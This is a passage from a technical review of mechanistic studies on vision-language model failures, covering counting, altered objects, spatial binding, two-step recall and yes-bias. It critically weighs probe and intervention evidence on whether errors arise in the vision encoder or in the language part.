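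The noisy pictures stand in for pictures that lack the evidence. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the probe gives a false alarm in no more than about 31% of LLaVA's errors where the evidence is missing. This assumption may be too optimistic, since errors are likely to include many difficult cases, such as objects between two colours.

When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, the model corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. This difference gives the probe some support, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained even though the model was attending more to the right region. Either attention was not the main problem in those cases, or the evidence was weaker than the probe indicated.

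### Where the count is lost

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, divide counting into registering the objects, representing their quantity, and turning the quantity into a number word. They first trained a very small model to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards and ignore the white ones. The model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures never had more than 49 black stones.

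The model never gave the right number for pictures with 50 to 99 black stones, although it counted up to 99 characters perfectly. Most often, it answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer. A probe on the vision encoder detected every stone, even on boards with 120.

The researchers also asked the model whether a picture and a string of characters contained the same number of items. For 50–99 items, it was right more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its true/false answers revealed a sense of quantity that its answers to "How many?" had not shown. The result does not show that the model had an exact count, because a rough sense of quantity is enough to reject a string of a very different length.

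Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy fell sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15, while a probe's estimate of the count was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes remained more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language part and lost a little accuracy in the last 20. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity internally but fails to turn it into the right word.

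The researchers have good evidence that the encoder registered the stones, but weaker evidence that the model counted them. Their probe classifies each token by whether it shows a black stone, and the researchers then add up the results outside the model. An intervention on the small model gives some evidence of counting, because on boards within its training range, hiding one to five of the detected stones lowered its answer by exactly that number. The researchers report no such test above 49 stones, where the model fails, and they did not give Qwen3-VL-32B the comparison task.

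The boards were also unusually easy to encode, because each stone lined up with the squares into which the model cuts the image. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden or varied objects in real photographs could cause additional perception errors. They also argue that more training data alone will not solve the problem. The large gains on CountQA since 2025 suggest that ordinary counting can improve a great deal, although they don't show whether data was responsible.

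### Repairing the output layer

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, conclude that models lose the count at the last step, in the output layer. They used images of one to nine identical shapes on a black background. The best model they tested, PaliGemma 2, gave the right number 74.9% of the time. A linear probe on LLaVA-OneVision's final activation identified the number almost perfectly, while the model's own output layer, using the same activation, scored about 30 points lower. The other four models of this type behaved similarly.

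The researchers then retrained only the output layer of each model, using images with shapes or colours that did not appear in the test.

| Model | Simple shapes, before → after | Real photographs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% → 89.3% | 66.7% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% → 81.1% | 46.1% → 49.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% → 80.1% | 62.6% → 65.6% |
| InternVL3 | 52.3% → 73.5% | 67.1% → 70.5% |
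| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% → 66.6% | 46.3% → 51.0% |
| Average | 61.0% → 78.1% | 57.8% → 62.2% |

The repair shows that the output layer caused some of the errors, but probably not all. An output layer is itself a linear formula applied to the final activation, so if the count were as easy to extract as the nearly perfect probe suggests, retraining that layer should have brought the models close to 100% on the simple shapes.

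The difference may be because the probe had an easier test. Each arrangement of shapes appears in 24 versions that differ only in shape or colour. Unless the researchers kept all versions of an arrangement together when they split the data, the probe could have recognised arrangements from its training. The retrained output layers were tested on new arrangements. The average gain on real photographs was only 4.5 points, or about 21 of the 480 test images, so most counting errors there have other causes.

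### Attention to altered parts

The counting errors on altered animals and logos may have a different cause, because the models tend to give the familiar number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited copy, such as a rabbit with four ears. The researchers marked the parts to be counted, and left out yes/no questions because a yes-bias would have made the results hard to interpret. Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones.

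In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the last token before the answer to the marked parts of the edited pictures was 35.2% higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 19.6% higher. More attention may produce better answers, but clearly visible parts might also attract more attention and be easier to count.

To test for a causal effect, Alzahrani and colleagues increased attention to the marked parts in 14 open models. Accuracy on the edited images rose by only 3.3 points on average, even though they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Warning the models that some images were edited raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the marked parts.

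Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models have the evidence but underuse it. Some of the evidence must have been available, since the attention change improved the models' answers without adding anything to the picture. But the improvement closed less than a tenth of the gap between ordinary and edited pictures. More attention may also do little when a part is missing, since there is nothing in its place to attend to. Models gave the familiar number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for at most 36% of those with a part added.

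### Where object order is represented

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied how models represent the positions of three objects in a row. Suppose a picture shows a red, a green and a blue square, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. A second picture has squares in other colours, and its question asks about the one on the right, which is black. Cui and colleagues copied the activation of the last token from the second run into the first and recorded Qwen2-VL-7B's answer:

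- When they replaced the activation at any layer up to 19, the model still answered "red".
- At layers 20 to 22, it answered "blue", the colour on the right in the first picture.
- From layer 23, it answered "black", the answer to the second question.

At layers 20 to 22, the activation therefore encoded a position but not a colour. The model seems to take the two hops in order, as a person might, first identifying the square the question refers to and then looking up its colour.

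The position information comes mainly from the vision encoder. Probes on the tokens entering the language part could tell left, middle and right objects apart almost perfectly. The background tokens above and below an object also consistently indicated its position. When Cui and colleagues swapped only the tokens of the left and right squares, the answer did not reliably change. When they swapped the whole strips containing the squares, including the background, the model answered as if the squares had changed places.

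The language part can also rebuild some of the position information. When the researchers removed this information from the encoder's output while keeping the colours, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping the square tokens in the middle layers of the language part now changed the answer.

Cui and colleagues also tested the idea on 2,687 ordinary photographs, with questions about whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. They strengthened the probes' learned directions across the whole image, without telling the models where the objects were. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82% and Gemma-3-4B's from 53% to 72%. Strengthening random directions of the same kind raised accuracy to 65% and 57%.

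These scores are probably too high, because the researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph. They report that the gains persist when they choose it on one set of photographs and test it on another. The study concerns the positions of two or three objects, so it does not show how models represent the order of more objects, or order by size.

### Two-step recall from images

Some multi-hop questions combine an image with a fact the model learned from text. To answer "In which country is this?" about a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, a model must recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared how well 14 models answered such questions when shown the image and when given the subject's name as text. They discarded questions where the model had failed to recognise the subject, so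 the comparison concerns the second hop, recalling the fact.

| Model | Name given as text | Image | Image, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with images. Each score comes from 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, but the large drops, mostly in LLaVA models, are not.

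Venhoff and colleagues attribute these drops in accuracy to how late the object in a picture becomes identifiable inside the model. A language model recalls facts about a name mainly in its early layers. In the LLaVA models, probes could identify the object only from the middle or late layers, after the layers that would look up the fact. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, probes could identify it from early layers.

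To test this explanation, the researchers took questions that the LLaVA models got wrong and their text-only versions got right, and copied early-layer activations from the text-only versions into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when the activations were copied to random positions. Late recognition therefore seems to explain part of the drop. Writing out reasoning helps most models, perhaps because a name the model has written is available as text from the first layer.

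*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) reports that four models failed on two-step questions mainly at the first hop, because they did not recognise the subject. Adding a distinctive detail to a model's reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter, helped it find the right name even after it had settled on a wrong one. A general description of the image barely helped. These results are compatible with those of Venhoff and colleagues, who had excluded the questions on which the first hop failed.

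A model that can do two hops separately can still fail when a question requires both. In Zhang's matching task, with shapes that have names, Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and find the letter of a named shape. Multiplying its accuracy on the two steps gives about 82%, but it got only 63% of the combined questions right.

### Attention and yes-bias

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tried to reduce yes-bias by redirecting attention. A model's input text usually begins with a start marker and general instructions, and these system tokens often receive most of the attention but add little information. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, Chan and colleagues moved all the attention from system tokens to the image and the question.

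The table shows results on three yes/no benchmarks. The last column gives sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published percentages assuming that every reply was yes or no.

| Benchmark | Right answers that are yes | Model's yes answers | Accuracy | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| NaturalBench, yes/no questions | 50% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
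| MME | 50% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 |

The intervention made the model answer yes less often on all three benchmarks. This raised accuracy on HallusionBench and NaturalBench, where the model had answered yes far too often, and lowered it on MME, where it already answered yes too rarely.

Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of the image and question, which is enough for many MME questions but not for questions about fine detail. The d′ values suggest a simpler explanation, at least for these benchmarks, which is that the intervention changed how readily the model said yes but barely changed its ability to tell yes cases from no cases. On POPE's adversarial questions, d′ rose from 1.94 to 2.12, so sensitivity may also have improved a little.

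On HallusionBench, moving all of the system tokens' attention to the question raised accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 51.5% when all of it was moved to the image. Deleting the attention had almost no effect. These results come from a model released in 2023, and newer models usually have a weaker yes-bias, so the same change might help them less.

### The vision encoder or the language part?

Several of these studies attribute errors to the language part of the model. Veikherman and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Alghisi and colleagues all find that the right information is present after encoding. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of ten models on images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes could detect the actual colour about equally well whether the model answered correctly or gave the usual colour,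 so the paper attributes the errors to how models weigh the image against prior knowledge.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) makes the same case with 83 examples on which changing the image had almost no effect on a model's answer. Probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished changed images from unchanged ones 72% to 79% of the time. The paper subtracts the percentage of answers that changed from the probes' accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. This exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would be right half the time. Detecting that an image has changed is also easier than extracting the detail needed to answer a question.

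Other evidence suggests that the encoder causes some of the errors. Alghisi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often failed on pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP, whose encoder many models use, represents as nearly the same. The language part then has little information for telling the pictures apart. Cui and colleagues corrected many errors by amplifying the encoder's position signal, which suggests that the signal can be too weak. But amplifying it could only strengthen information that was already there, so the results could also mean that the language part makes too little use of a weak signal.

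A third view is that failures come from a mismatch between the model's vision and language parts. According to *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), a model can fail to recognise a concept that both parts represent if the concept is missing from the training data that pairs images with text. Models whose two parts represent concepts more similarly make fewer of these errors, although this correlation alone doesn't show that the mismatch causes them.

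Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of pictures. Large shapes, stones aligned with the model's image squares and objects with a clear colour are easy for an encoder, so the remaining errors are more likely to arise later in the model. Crowded scenes and tiny objects might give a different result. The studies also use different standards for deciding whether a model has the information. Pang and colleagues require only that a probe can detect every stone, while Zhang also checks whether the information reaches the position where the model writes its answer.

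*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined where models lose information by comparing their answers with probes at the encoder, the connector and the output of the language part. Zhang's similar comparison suggests that the location depends on the task. For exact copies of shapes, the result of the comparison reached the answer position, but the model did not use it. For matching the same part of two different objects, such as an ear on each of two cats, the information was present in the image tokens but never reached the answer position. In this matching task, probes on the marked regions were 14 to 26 points more accurate than probes at the answer position.

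Zhang traced the second failure to a few attention heads, the units within each layer that have their own attention weights. Training only the heads that compare the two images, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on this task by 25 to 28 points. This is strong evidence that the encoder had supplied usable information for many of the questions the models got wrong.
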